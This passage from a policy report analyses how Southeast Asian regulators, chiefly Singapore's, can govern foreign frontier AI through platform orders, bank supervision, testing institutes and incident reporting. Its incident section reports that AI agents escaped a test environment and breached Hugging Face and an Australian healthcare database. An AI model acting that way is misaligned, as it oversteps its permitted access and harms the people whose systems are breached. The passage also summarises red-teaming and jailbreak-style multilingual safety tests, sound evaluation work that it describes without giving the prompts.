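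### Orders about AI-generated images

The commission's rules on intimate and child abuse images cover generated pictures as well as real ones. The commission can also order six services (Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, X, TikTok and HardwareZone) to disable a whole class of material, including future posts, which is broader than the orders it can give other platforms. Such orders would suit a chatbot better than Vietnam's or Indonesia's removal requests, which apply to existing material.

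X is on this list, and Grok posts its replies on X. If Grok began publishing sexual images of Singaporeans again, the commission could order X to keep that class of image from users in Singapore. X could comply by changing Grok or by filtering its posts. Singapore did not join its neighbours in blocking Grok in January 2026, when the commission had not yet opened.

The list does not include Grok's own website and app, ChatGPT, Gemini or any other stand-alone AI service. The commission can still send an ordinary order to an unlisted platform, but the Act's definition of intimate image abuse requires someone to share, advertise or offer the picture. If a man uses an app to make a fake nude picture of a colleague and only keeps it on his phone, the commission would have trouble acting against him or the app's provider.

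### Why companies comply

The fines are too small to explain why large companies obey. Meta's revenue in 2024 was more than US$160 billion, which is over S$1 million every three minutes. Singapore also has only about six million people, so losing users there would do little harm to a global platform.

Companies probably comply because they run much of their Asian business from Singapore. Google and Meta have their Asia-Pacific headquarters there, and two of the companies on the Ministry of Law's lists, TikTok Pte. Ltd. and WeChat International Pte. Ltd., are Singapore companies. Officials can therefore send orders to a local office, and courts can reach directors and bank accounts. Singapore's courts have a good reputation in commercial disputes, so companies can expect a fair hearing but also expect judgments to be enforced. The orders are also usually easy to obey. Adding a notice to a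 post takes Facebook little effort and does it much less harm than a public quarrel with the government that hosts its regional staff.

Malaysia comes closest to sharing these conditions, with a similar common-law system and the data centres in Johor. It issues far more orders than Singapore. In the first two months of 2026, platforms met 90 per cent of its 115,161 requests to remove content, according to Malay Mail (2026). Singapore issued 190 POFMA corrections in almost seven years.

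Malaysia's figure and Vietnam's 94 per cent show that governments can get posts deleted without narrow orders or Singapore's courts. Both probably matter more when an order requires a company to change its product, as the Meta directives did. A company is more likely to assign engineers to the work if the order makes clear what counts as finished and the company expects officials not to keep adding demands.

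Indonesia, Thailand, the Philippines and Vietnam have many more users than Singapore. Some platforms have offices in these countries, but few run their regional business from them. The reach of Indonesia's ban on content that causes "community anxiety" is also much harder to predict than that of a POFMA order about one sentence. Cambodia, Laos, Myanmar and Timor-Leste have neither large markets nor regional headquarters, and companies have little reason to trust their courts. Brunei's courts follow the common law, as Singapore's do, but its market is tiny.

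Singapore's advantages extend to some AI developers, including Google. OpenAI announced a Singapore office in 2024. But a developer that only publishes open-weight models has no service in Singapore to switch off and may have no staff there.

### What an order could require of a chatbot or a model

POFMA best fits the case of the chatbot that recommends ibuprofen to people with dengue symptoms. "Ibuprofen is safe for dengue fever" is a false statement of fact, and a minister could easily argue that correcting it protects public health. Under a targeted correction order, the provider could also use its chat records to warn everyone who had received the advice, which a block cannot do.

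It is uncertain whether POFMA allows this. A targeted order goes to an "internet intermediary", a service through which users see other people's material, but a chatbot writes its own replies. The minister might treat the provider as the author and order an ordinary correction. But a correction would leave the false statement in place, so the chatbot could repeat the advice to the next patient. To prevent that, the minister would have to order the provider to stop communicating the falsehood, a power no minister has yet used. The police could not send the provider an implementation directive, because bad advice is not a scam and the service is not designated. Medical advice is also not among the five harms that the commission now handles.

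None of the five laws lets officials examine a frontier model before its release. Each depends on content already visible online or a service already in public use. The commission can demand documents from a platform, but its purpose is to address harm to particular victims. If a new model could help a novice make a pathogen, officials would have no post to correct or victim's complaint to act on. Singapore instead relies on its safety institute's voluntary testing agreements with developers and its financial regulator's AI guidelines for banks that use the developers' models.

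## Holding local institutions responsible for the foreign models they use

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, licenses every bank in Singapore and can hold a bank responsible for the results of any model it chooses to use, although it cannot order a developer in California to retrain that model. Any government in the region can likewise hold its own ministries responsible, as well as institutions that need its permission to operate, such as insurers and private hospitals.

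A regulator can easily establish authority over a local bank that uses a foreign model and penalize it, as with the Jakarta hospital that runs a chatbot through an API. The bank also has to find out how the model behaves, which spares the regulator much of that work, but the bank cannot fix a bad model.

### The MAS guidelines of October 2026

MAS issued its Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management on 7 October 2026, after consulting on a draft from November 2025. They cover all financial institutions and all kinds of AI, and institutions may adopt them in two stages (Tan, 2026, *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector*). The first stage starts on 7 October 2027 and covers oversight by directors and risk management systems. The second, due a year later, covers staff skills and controls over each AI tool from design to retirement (Digital Policy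 Alert, *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*).

Under the draft, summarised in Baker McKenzie's *Singapore*, a bank first identifies where it uses AI and keeps an up-to-date inventory of its AI models, the systems built on them and their uses. Tools that only follow fixed rules, such as calculators, don't count. Keeping the inventory is difficult because AI often arrives in updates to software the bank already has. The trade association ASIFMA (2026), which represents about 150 banks, asset managers and other firms in Asia, told MAS that recording full details of every use would be a huge burden and might discourage banks from adopting AI. It proposed a short entry for low-risk uses and a full one for the rest. That seems reasonable, since a bank has to list a tool before it can judge the risk.

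The bank then rates each use for impact (how much harm an error could do), complexity (how hard the AI is to understand) and reliance (how far staff depend on it). It does this once as if it had no safeguards and again with them in place. ASIFMA objected to using complexity, arguing that risk comes from how a bank uses AI. A simple scoring formula that refuses mortgages can do more damage than a frontier model that drafts memos, but a bank is less able to predict how a frontier model will fail, which is a good reason to test it more.

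The bank then tests the AI in proportion to its rating. The draft also called for an independent review before launch, monitoring afterwards, controls on changes to the AI, and a contingency plan for high-risk uses. These controls belong to the second stage, so a bank has until October 2028 to meet them. By then it will probably have changed models several times.

ASIFMA objected most strongly to covering AI that a bank doesn't buy itself. For example, a debt-collection firm working for the bank may contact borrowers with a chatbot the bank has never seen. ASIFMA said most of its members would limit the guidelines to AI that the institution procures. MAS seems not to have accepted this limit. Institutions will be accountable for AI in the services delivered to them or their customers, including AI that third parties develop or operate, according to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable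 for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026). The broad scope makes sense because a bank could otherwise escape responsibility by hiring a contractor to run the same model.

### What MAS can do when a bank falls short

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) cannot fine a bank for departing from the good practices on AI it published in 2024, but its inspectors can compare the bank's conduct with them and give it a worse risk profile, which may bring closer scrutiny (Kashyap, 2026, *If AI Rules Must Wait, Southeast Asia Should Set the Terms*). MAS treats its guidelines in general the same way, and a bank that ignores them commits no offence. MAS also issues binding notices on matters such as outsourcing and technology risk.

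The Monetary Authority of Singapore's (MAS) treatment of DBS, the country's largest bank, shows how much pressure a financial supervisor can apply. In May 2023, after repeated failures of the bank's digital services, MAS raised the extra capital DBS had to hold to about S$1.6 billion. That November, it barred the bank for six months from acquiring new businesses and making non-essential IT changes. By comparison, the highest fine for a company under Singapore's online falsehoods law is S$1 million. DBS still owns the extra capital, unlike money paid as a fine, but the requirement limits how much the bank can lend or pay to shareholders.

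These measures followed failures that were obvious to customers. A model that wrongly turns down one shopkeeper in fifty would not attract the same attention, and MAS would learn of it only through the bank's own tests, complaints or an inspection.

### A bank that uses a foreign model for loan decisions

Suppose a Singapore bank uses a US developer's model, through a paid API, to assess loan applications from small firms. The model reads each firm's accounts, invoices and covering letter, writes a summary and recommends approval or refusal, and a loan officer then makes the decision.

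The bank's inventory lists the model, its version, its purpose and who is in charge of it. The bank rates the impact as high because refusing a loan can force a shop to close. The reliance rating depends on how often officers overrule the model. If they follow it in 98 cases out of 100, the bank should rate reliance as though the model made the decision. Classification under Vietnam's high-risk list, by contrast, depends only on whether an officer approves the loan.

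The bank might test the model on 1,000 old applications and compare its recommendations with what happened to the loans, although the bank doesn't know whether the people it refused would have repaid. It could also change one detail at a time, such as replacing a Chinese owner's name with a Malay one, and check that the recommendation stays the same. It would have to run each application several times, since the model's answers vary. After launch, staff would need to track complaints, unpaid loans and cases where officers disagreed with the model.

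The bank can do all of this without the developer's help, but it cannot find out what the developer already knows about the model's faults or stop the developer from changing the model. Kashyap argues that institutions should use contracts to secure this information and control over changes, and lists most of the terms below.

| Contract term | What the bank would do with it | What it can do without it |
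|---|---|---|
| Notice of model changes, with the old version still available | Repeat its tests before switching | Run the same old applications every day and look for different answers |
| Test results and known weaknesses | Aim its own tests at the weak points | Test more widely and use the model for less |
| Incident reports by a deadline | Check whether its own loans have the same fault | Wait for complaints and unpaid loans |
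| Cooperation with inspections | Show MAS evidence from the developer | Very little |
| Right to suspend use | Stop at once without paying a penalty | Avoid long commitments and keep another supplier ready |

Kashyap says that if the developer refuses, the model may still be safe, but the bank can verify less and must test more, narrow the use or decline to rely on it. The bank could keep the model for summaries and have officers make their own recommendations. It could also run an open-weight model on its own servers. That model would change only when the bank changed it, but the bank would have to maintain the safeguards itself.

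A developer's refusal to cooperate with inspections matters most, because the bank has no other way to see how the developer trained and tested the model. The right to suspend use of the model matters least, because the bank can stop sending requests without it, though it may have to keep paying.

The bank has a better chance of getting documents if they already exist. Kashyap suggests using the template in the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose models. Schwab and colleagues describe an argument that a developer can supply full documentation in Europe and much less elsewhere, because it can sell the same model everywhere and change only the paperwork. Sending the European documents to Singapore would therefore take the developer little effort. MAS could make it more awkward to refuse by telling every bank to ask for them.

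### Why tests in English say little about Thai or Indonesian

Most of the test results a developer can hand over will be from tests in English, and success in English is poor evidence of success in other languages. Kashyap goes further, writing that English results reveal "nothing" about how a model reads Thai medical notes or Indonesian loan files. That is slightly too strong, since a model that cannot add up an English invoice will probably fail on a Thai one too.

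Some of the difficulties never arise in English. Thai documents usually give the year in the Buddhist calendar, which is 543 years ahead, so 2569 means 2026. A model that misses this might misdate a firm's accounts by more than five centuries. Thai writers also don't put spaces between words. In Indonesian, a full stop separates thousands, so Rp12.500 is 12,500 rupiah, not 12.5, and a shopkeeper may write "jt" for million. An English test therefore cannot show whether a model handles these conventions.

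An average over all languages can also hide the problem. If a model reads 98 per cent of English files correctly but only 80 per cent of Thai ones, and one file in ten is Thai, its overall score is about 96 per cent. That score may satisfy managers even though the model misreads one Thai file in five. The bank needs a separate score for each language, based on its own customers' files.

### Banking in Indonesia, and hospitals and ministries

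Indonesia's banking regulator, Otoritas Jasa Keuangan (OJK), published guidance on AI governance in banks in April 2025. The guidance covers the whole life of an AI system and stresses accountability and human oversight, much as the MAS guidelines do. OJK chose guidance rather than a regulation, so a bank would not be punished simply for departing from it.

OJK's firmer powers come from a 2022 regulation on banks' use of information technology. Banks must make sure their IT suppliers give OJK access for audits, and must keep their electronic systems in Indonesian data centres unless OJK allows otherwise. If OJK decided that sending loan files to a model abroad falls under the data centre rule, it could refuse permission before the bank started, or attach conditions such as tests in Indonesian. MAS has no equivalent step for AI models and relies on inspecting banks afterwards. OJK's approach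 gives more control, but a regulator with few AI specialists could delay useful tools without learning much about them.

Many health regulators already license medical devices. In Singapore, software intended for diagnosis or treatment counts as a medical device, and its maker must normally register it with the Health Sciences Authority. Because the rules depend on the maker's intended purpose, they don't cover a frontier developer that says its chatbot isn't for medical use, but they do cover a company that turns the same model into a diagnostic tool. The health ministry's 2021 guidelines on AI in healthcare also give separate advice to developers and to the hospitals that use their products.

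Regulators can require a licensed hospital to test what it offers patients, whoever built the model. In the case of the chatbot that recommends ibuprofen to people with dengue symptoms, Indonesia's health ministry could require every hospital that provides a chatbot to test it on fever questions in Indonesian and Javanese, and to switch it off if it fails. This would protect patients who use the hospital's chatbot, but not those who use the developer's own app at home.

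A ministry that buys AI can set conditions before it signs the contract. In 2023 the team behind Pair, a writing assistant for Singapore's civil servants, reached an agreement with Microsoft meant to prevent Microsoft and OpenAI, whose models Pair used, from seeing official data. Governments have tended to bargain over data because leaks are an obvious danger. A tender could also require test results in Malay or Tagalog, notice of updates and a right to cancel. Procurement conditions need no new statute, and a supplier that dislikes them can decline to bid. They cover only the product the government buys, so citizens using the same model elsewhere benefit only if the supplier decides to offer everyone the same version.

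### Leicht's case for governing deployment

Anton Leicht's January 2026 essay *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* makes the broadest case for concentrating on how a country uses AI. By middle powers he means countries of some weight outside the United States and China. Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, wrote it for AI safety campaigners, many of whom want these countries to influence how frontier developers build their models.

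He argues that this no longer works. A market-entry rule is in effect a rule about development if a company has to change its training to comply. The EU's privacy law spread abroad partly because few politicians paid attention while officials built it up. AI now gets constant attention, and a developer that finds a foreign rule too burdensome can ask the US government to push back. He therefore considers substantial enforcement of the EU's AI Act unrealistic if the Act ever becomes a real burden on frontier developers. Trying to enforce such rules also uses up leverage that a country could use for its own interests.

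Leicht wants middle powers to work on what they control, including defences against misuse and the effects of AI on their economies. In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) add that these countries can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. Leicht doesn't want them to remain customers for ever. Tom Reed, who interviewed him for a podcast, reports that Leicht favours a group of allied democracies building its own frontier models for about US$500 billion over four years.

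The argument about leverage applies more strongly to Southeast Asia, where no single market is close to the size of the EU's. But Leicht's contrast between development and deployment omits much of what governments in the region ask for, which is changes to a foreign company's product that don't affect its training. X restricted Grok's images without anyone retraining a model from scratch, and a provider can add a dengue warning to its chatbot in one country.

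A deeper difficulty, according to Schwab and colleagues, is that no single application reveals everything a model can do. A bank could test its loan assistant perfectly and never discover that the same model can help someone attack a computer network. They found that only 22 per cent of the provisions they mapped in twenty jurisdictions were in binding law. Most of these governments have therefore not seriously tried to bind developers, so it is hard to say from experience whether they could.

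### Where no deployer stands in between

The indirect route doesn't reach the many people who use frontier models with no licensed institution involved. MAS faced this problem in November 2026, when its managing director, Chia Der Jiun, advised consumers not to give AI agents the login details of their financial accounts. He said there were too few safeguards to ensure that the agents act safely and follow their users' instructions, according to AsiaOne's *Don't give AI agents your financial accounts login details* (2026). The customer's bank has a licence, but the company that makes the agent may not. MAS can tell banks to look for unusual logins, but it can do little about the agent itself beyond warning the public.

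Small institutions pose a different problem because they cannot bargain. A large Singapore bank might persuade a frontier developer to change a contract, but a rural bank in Java will get the standard terms. If its regulator insists on better ones, the rural bank may have to give up the model. The burden would then fall hardest on the smallest institutions, and only large banks would have the technology.

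Local institutions would benefit from acting together. MAS has published a risk-management toolkit that it wrote with 24 banks, insurers and other firms, according to Mondo Visione's *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Partners Industry To Develop AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026). Singapore's banking association followed with a handbook on safeguards for generative AI, described in Rajah & Tann Asia's *Best Practices for AI Governance and Risk Management*. Both help a bank manage its own AI, but neither gives the bank more bargaining power with developers. A banking association could also negotiate one set of terms for all its members, or test a popular model once in the local language and share the results.

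Supervisors could also use the inventories to find models that many banks share. Bird & Bird's *Singapore* lists dependence on a few outside AI providers among the risks that concerned MAS. Each bank knows only its own suppliers, but MAS could compare the inventories and see, for example, that most lenders use one model to assess small firms. If a bank then reported a fault in it, MAS could warn the others the same day. The inventories would give MAS better information about the use of foreign models than any Southeast Asian regulator gets from registration.

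Rules for deployers do not cover criminals who use the models themselves. A fraudster who clones a customer's voice, or a hacker who uses a model to find a hole in a bank's software, has signed no contract with the bank and will not keep an inventory. The bank is the victim, and choosing its own models carefully will not protect it. MAS and the banking association responded in July 2026 by forming a task force on cyber risks from frontier models, as Tan reported. This is the defensive work Leicht recommends, so misuse is a stronger objection to relying on deployers than to his wider argument. But defenders have to keep up with each new model, and they would be better prepared if they could test it before criminals could use it.

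## Technical staff, testing and access to the models

To judge a frontier model, a government needs staff who can test it and enough access to see the behaviour that worries officials. The staff have to write questions in the languages people use, repeat them enough times to estimate how often the model fails, and bring in doctors, lawyers or security engineers who can recognise a bad answer. They should also be able to notice what a developer's own test report leaves out.

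### Four levels of access

Any official with a phone can test a chatbot. This is enough to find faults that appear in ordinary replies, such as Grok's sexual images or a chatbot recommending ibuprofen to people with dengue symptoms. It also tests the complete product, with the provider's filters and hidden instructions in place. But a small team typing questions by hand will probably manage only a few hundred a week, and the provider may change the model during the test.

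Testers with an API account can send thousands of requests automatically, often to a fixed version of the model. Suppose Indonesia's health ministry wrote 20 questions about fever, translated them into four languages and asked each question 25 times in each language, producing 2,000 replies. If each reply ran to 500 tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) and the provider charged US$25 per million tokens, the replies would cost US$25. A doctor who took 30 seconds to judge each one would need about 17 hours. However, the API normally leaves out the app's own filters and instructions, so the ministry would have to reproduce any failure in the app before complaining about the app. Some providers also forbid hostile testing in their terms of use, and testers who ignore this can lose their accounts.

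Neither method shows what a model could do without its safeguards. A model that refuses to explain how to make a pathogen may still be able to do so. Testers need a version that answers everything, which the provider can supply by switching off filters or training the model differently. They can then run a human uplift test, which compares novices who have the model with novices who have only the internet. Schwab and colleagues mapped AI rules in twenty jurisdictions and found this kind of test in only two documents: the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose models and the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) account of its approach.

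Pre-release access lets testers examine a model while the developer can still fix or delay it. Testers may receive the product with its safeguards, a version without them, or both. According to Schwab and colleagues, outside evaluators report that access is inconsistent and lasts days rather than weeks.

| Access | What testers can find out | What they cannot find out | Who can get it |
|---|---|---|---|
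| Public use | Whether ordinary users receive harmful replies | How often rare failures occur | Anyone |
| API | Failure rates, and differences between languages and versions | What the model could do without safeguards | Anyone who pays, within the provider's terms |
| Safeguards removed | Dangerous abilities, and how much the safeguards matter | How the public will use the model | Bodies the developer trusts |
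| Pre-release | Problems the developer can still fix before launch | Faults that appear only in wide use | Bodies the developer chooses |

Open-weight models are an exception because anyone with enough computing power can remove their safeguards and test them without asking permission, though only after the developer releases the weights.

### Singapore's safety institute

Singapore's AI Safety Institute is based in the Digital Trust Centre, a national research centre at Nanyang Technological University, which runs it with IMDA, the media regulator. The institute says its tasks are to develop policy, do technical work on AI safety and cooperate with similar institutes abroad. Its four areas of interest are testing, safe model design and deployment, content assurance, and governance. It has no power to order a company to do anything.

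The institute has not published its staff numbers or budget. The closest available figure is a S$50 million grant that IMDA and the National Research Foundation gave the Digital Trust Centre, which houses the institute. The grant started in October 2022, before the institute existed, and also pays for research on other trust technologies. In 2025 the UK's AISI had about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. The centre's entire grant is less than half of AISI's budget for one year.

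IMDA's role gives the institute an unusual advantage, because its findings can quickly reach officials who already send legal orders to platforms. But a poor test result does not give IMDA the power to order a developer to change a model.

Singapore has also published a good deal of advice on testing. Its AI Verify framework and a 2026 starter kit cover red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave, and attacks that hide instructions in the text a model reads. Schwab and colleagues found that nobody is required to use these methods. The only firm commitment they identified was the government's promise, in its 2023 national AI strategy, to test frontier models. The health authorities' 2026 guidance goes a little further, with three provisions on testing the model itself rather than the product built on it, but the authorities cannot enforce them.

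### Tests in the region's languages

In late 2024 IMDA and the US nonprofit Humane Intelligence organised a red-teaming exercise on cultural bias. Fifty-four people from nine Asian countries, including Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Vietnam, took part in person, and more than 300 joined online. They tried to get four models to produce biased statements in English and their own languages. The models were Anthropic's Claude, Meta's Llama, Aya from the Canadian company Cohere, and Singapore's SEA-LION. Reviewers then checked the replies participants had flagged.

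About seven in ten of the confirmed cases were in regional languages, and most needed only a single ordinary prompt. That share also depends on how many attempts people made in each language, so it does not show that the models failed more than twice as often in Thai or Vietnamese as in English. The exercise still produced evidence that an English-speaking test team would have missed. A team in California, for example, might not know which remarks about a Malaysian ethnic group are insulting.

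Singapore also led a joint multilingual test for the international network of safety institutes, which it and nine other members launched in November 2024. The institutes tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, in ten languages. They used more than 6,000 newly translated prompts covering privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to trick the model into ignoring its safeguards. Human reviewers and another AI model graded the replies.

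The strength of the safeguards varied with the language and the kind of harm, and the AI grader was less reliable in some languages than in others. The grader's reliability matters to a ministry with few staff because automatic grading takes the least staff time when there are thousands of replies to check. If the grader is poor at Khmer, the ministry still needs Khmer speakers to read the replies.

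The design was better suited to comparing methods than to certifying a model. Spread evenly, 6,000 prompts come to about 120 for each combination of language and type of harm. By the rule of thumb applied earlier to maps, a model that passed all 120 could still fail as often as one time in 40. Malay was the only language native to Southeast Asia on the list, which left out Indonesian, Thai, Vietnamese and Tagalog.

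The network then tested AI agents. In an exercise whose results were published in July 2025, Singapore led the work on leaks of sensitive information and fraud, while the UK led on hacking. The network's joint tests have given Singapore's staff experience that no other government in the region has had the chance to gain.

### What the other governments have

Malaysia has the clearest published budget. It set up a National AI Office in December 2024 with RM10 million, according to MyDIGITAL's *Budget 2025 Accelerates Malaysia’s Transformation in AI*. TechNode Global reported that the 2026 budget gave the office almost RM20 million (US$4.7 million) for work that included training skilled people and strengthening digital infrastructure. These sums are therefore a poor measure of Malaysia's ability to test models.

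On 28 July 2026 the government launched a permanent company, AI Malaysia Berhad, to take over from the office. The company includes a new Malaysia AI Safety Institute (MY-AISafe), which is to give regulators and organisations technical help in evaluating AI risks, according to GovInsider's *Malaysia sets up permanent corporation and safety institute*. Malaysia has not published a staff number or a separate budget for the institute.

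The AI Governance Bill may connect MY-AISafe to an agency that can act on its findings. The consultation paper proposed a central AI authority working alongside existing regulators, according to the law firm Rahmat Lim (2026). The Star's *Gobind* (2026) reported that the digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, has said high-risk systems will face testing and human oversight. If the authority could order changes based on MY-AISafe's tests, Malaysia would have an enforcement power that Singapore lacks.

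| Country | Bodies most likely to judge a model | Published money |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | AI Safety Institute, IMDA | S$50 million for the centre housing the institute |
| Malaysia | MY-AISafe, communications regulator | RM10 million and almost RM20 million for the former AI office; none for MY-AISafe |
| Vietnam | Ministry of Science and Technology, cybersecurity police | No figure for testing |
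| Indonesia | Communications ministry, state research agency BRIN | No figure for testing |
| Thailand | Electronic Transactions Development Agency, state computing research centre NECTEC | No figure for testing |
| Philippines | Cybercrime centre, National Privacy Commission | No figure for testing |

None of these governments has published the number of staff who can test a frontier model.

In Vietnam, the Ministry of Science and Technology runs the AI Law's portal and inspections, but the police took over responsibility for information security in 2025, so the officials who read AI providers' dossiers are in a different ministry from those with the most practice in investigating cyberattacks. Indonesia has a similar division. The communications ministry can block a chatbot, while BRIN has a research centre for AI and cybersecurity but no authority over companies. Both governments could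 assemble a testing team from existing staff if their agencies agreed to share them.

Thailand's Electronic Transactions Development Agency, which is preparing the AI law, also runs a clinic that advises organisations on AI governance. The Philippine cybercrime centre gave no details of its check on Grok, so the centre's testing skills are hard to judge.

The poorer members have more basic gaps. Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar were still developing national AI strategies in early 2026, and Timor-Leste's digital plan did not mention AI, according to Fulcrum's *What is Shaping Artificial Intelligence (AI) Governance Policies in Southeast Asia?*. Cambodia, Myanmar and Timor-Leste had no personal data protection law. Only about 34 per cent of people in Timor-Leste used the internet in 2023, so its government has good reason to spend on internet access before model testing. Brunei is better prepared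 on paper. It has an AI ethics guide and a data protection order, both from 2025, but the guide is voluntary.

International AI readiness indices don't fill this gap. Oxford Insights, a British consultancy, ranked Singapore second in the world in its 2024 index, but the index mainly measures how well prepared a government is to use AI in public services, which it can do well with foreign models it has never tested.

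*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), from the China-based World Internet Conference, looks more directly at safety. It assessed 24 countries on 22 indicators using public information. Fewer than 40 per cent had relatively stable arrangements for red-teaming and safety audits, and about a quarter had them for reporting incidents and near misses. Countries did best on institutions and organisation, which fits Southeast Asia's experience, since founding an office is quicker than training people to work in it. But an assessment of public documents can easily miss skilled staff whom a government doesn't advertise, or credit an institute that has barely begun to hire.

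### The 2026 agreements with Microsoft and Anthropic

Singapore's government has tried to improve its access to models through agreements with companies. IMDA signed one with Microsoft on 12 June 2026. The two will develop ways to test models, including their safety in different languages, and share information on good practice, according to *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI* (Lee, 2026). Microsoft has similar agreements with the safety institutes of the UK and the United States.

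The agreement followed alarm over Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software. Anthropic withheld it from the public and gave selected firms access so they could repair their systems. IMDA told Lee that earlier access lets "trusted partners" strengthen their defences, which suggests that Singapore wanted to become one.

Microsoft was a useful partner but could offer only part of this. IMDA acknowledged that Microsoft was not a leading frontier developer like Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. Microsoft has its own models and sells access to many others through its cloud business, but it probably cannot give Singapore an unreleased OpenAI or Anthropic model without the developer's consent.

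On 14 October Singapore reached an agreement with Anthropic, a leading developer, which promised the digital development ministry technical exchanges on evaluating its models and cooperation on training and responsible use. CNA's *Anthropic opens Singapore office, signs AI safety agreement with government* (2026) also lists incident response. But *Anthropic signs MOU with Singapore on AI safety* (Koh, 2026) reports that Michael Sellitto, Anthropic's head of policy for the Asia-Pacific, said Singapore does not receive priority access to unreleased models. He added that organisations in Singapore, like those anywhere else, could apply to the company's cyber verification programme.

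Both agreements are memoranda of understanding, which normally create no enforceable duties. "Technical exchanges" could mean anything from a yearly presentation to engineers working together on a test. Sellitto's statement doesn't rule out an occasional invitation to test a model early, but Singapore cannot count on one. When Anthropic's Singapore office opened, it was advertising 12 jobs in fields such as sales, marketing, recruitment and finance, so the engineers who could answer detailed questions about a model will probably be in other countries.

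Singapore had more to offer Anthropic than any of its neighbours did. Koh reports that Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, GIC, led a US$30 billion investment round in Anthropic in February 2026, and that more than 1,500 government technology officers use the company's coding tool. Singapore also ranks second among 121 countries in use of Claude relative to population. If these ties have not brought Singapore priority access to Anthropic's models, Indonesia and the Philippines are unlikely to get it by requesting it.

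GIC's investment in Anthropic also creates a conflict of interest, because the state profits when Anthropic does well and a state institute judges the safety of Anthropic's products. GIC doesn't run the institute. The institute could reassure outsiders by publishing its methods and treating all developers alike.

### Testing bodies without the power to act

Schwab and colleagues' August 2026 mapping allows a comparison with governments outside the region. They collected laws, guidelines, strategies and bills from twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer, working from official texts between 8 June and 30 July. They included documents that defined general-purpose AI, or a type of it such as generative AI, as something they governed, and documents that dealt with a risk specific to such AI. They recorded every provision on assessment of large-scale risks, testing, prohibitions and serious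 incidents, and noted where a full search found nothing on one of these subjects. AI software did much of the extraction, and outside experts reviewed the findings for each jurisdiction.

Of the 382 provisions found in 101 documents, 85, or 22 per cent, were binding and in force. The European Union and Brazil accounted for 44 of the 85, while ten jurisdictions had none. Singapore had 27 provisions in 13 documents, but only one on assessing large-scale risks.

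The gap between activity and legal force was widest for testing. Of 136 provisions on testing and verification, six were binding, and only two of those required the company that built a model to test it, one in the European Union and one in South Korea. Ninety allowed or required organisations to assess themselves. Most provisions named a test without stating what result would count as a failure, so a company could comply without learning whether its model was acceptable.

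Apart from the EU's AI Office, the bodies that evaluate advanced AI in these jurisdictions lack the power to act on their results. The UK's AISI, for example, tests models that companies choose to submit and publishes its findings, but it cannot make the companies change anything.

Developers share unreleased models with testers partly because a bad result does not lead straight to a penalty, so an institute that could impose fines might be given fewer models to test. A government can keep testing separate from enforcement by having the institute test models and requiring it to report serious findings to a regulator. Singapore could do this easily because IMDA already works with the institute, but it would also need a law that lets IMDA order changes to a model or suspend it.

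The mapping covers what documents require, so it doesn't record whether a testing body has enough staff or money to use its powers in practice. Companies can also feel bound by guidance that has no legal force. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey", and Singapore's banks have good reason to treat MAS guidelines similarly. The 22 per cent figure may therefore understate the pressure companies feel, though mostly for local firms that depend on the regulator's goodwill.

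Singapore is the only ASEAN member in the sample, so the results are weak evidence about the other ten. Vietnam is the most important omission. Schwab and colleagues conclude that no provider outside the EU has a binding duty to report serious AI incidents, but Vietnam's AI Law contains one. Including Vietnam might not have changed their count, because its law covers all AI systems and may not have met their requirement that rules be specific to general-purpose models.

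### How governments learn of incidents

Testing before release will miss some faults, so governments also need to hear about accidents. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached an Australian healthcare database. According to Koh, the public learned of it only in September, when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese revealed it. OpenAI had disclosed in July that its agents had left a test environment and breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, but that announcement did not make the Australian case public.

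Australia was better prepared on paper than any Southeast Asian state. It had a safety institute, and Schwab and colleagues counted 45 Australian provisions on general-purpose AI, the most outside the EU. But only two concerned reporting serious incidents, and neither imposed a binding duty on model developers. A government with fewer specialists and weaker cybersecurity might never learn of such a breach unless the company told it.

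Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, has called for an independent global body to govern AI. Its senior minister, K. Shanmugam, has called on frontier developers to share information about AI-related cyber incidents promptly. Sellitto replied that Anthropic would share such information as quickly as it responsibly could. Some delay is reasonable because announcing a flaw before it is fixed can help attackers. But the company decides what counts as responsible, and it may also want to delay bad publicity.

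According to Schwab and colleagues, a duty to report needs four things: someone to receive the report, a definition of what must be reported, a deadline and a consequence for not reporting. Singapore's appeal to developers names a recipient and roughly defines what to report. Vietnam's AI Law has both of these and a deadline, but still has no clear fine for missing it.

Even Vietnam's rule might not cover a case like Australia's. The law covers foreign organisations that take part in AI activities in Vietnam. If an agent being tested in the United States broke into a hospital's records in Hanoi, the company could argue that it had not supplied any system in Vietnam, and the hospital would have to notice the breach itself. A better rule would apply to any developer whose system causes serious harm in the country, even if the system was not on sale there, and would let the developer tell officials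 in confidence before telling the public.

Governments would also gain from comparing reports. Schwab and colleagues found no instrument that created a body to combine incidents across providers and models. A breach in Malaysia may look like an ordinary hacking case until officials learn of a similar one in Thailand. Governments could use the planned ASEAN AI Safety Network to share such reports.

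### Whether data protection authorities could do the job

Some European officials want data protection authorities to supervise AI because they already know the subject and have experience with technology companies. According to Fulcrum, the European Data Protection Board has encouraged governments to appoint them as market supervisors under the EU's AI Act. The idea also has a basis in Southeast Asia, where Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission helped write the country's AI governance framework and the AI Verify tests.

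Such authorities have already changed chatbots elsewhere. Italy's data protection authority stopped ChatGPT from processing Italians' data in March 2023, and OpenAI restored the service about a month later after adding privacy notices, an age check and a way to object to the use of personal data in training. In South Korea, DeepSeek suspended new downloads of its app in February 2025 while the data protection commission examined it, and resumed them in April. Both authorities used a general privacy law, without needing an AI statute.

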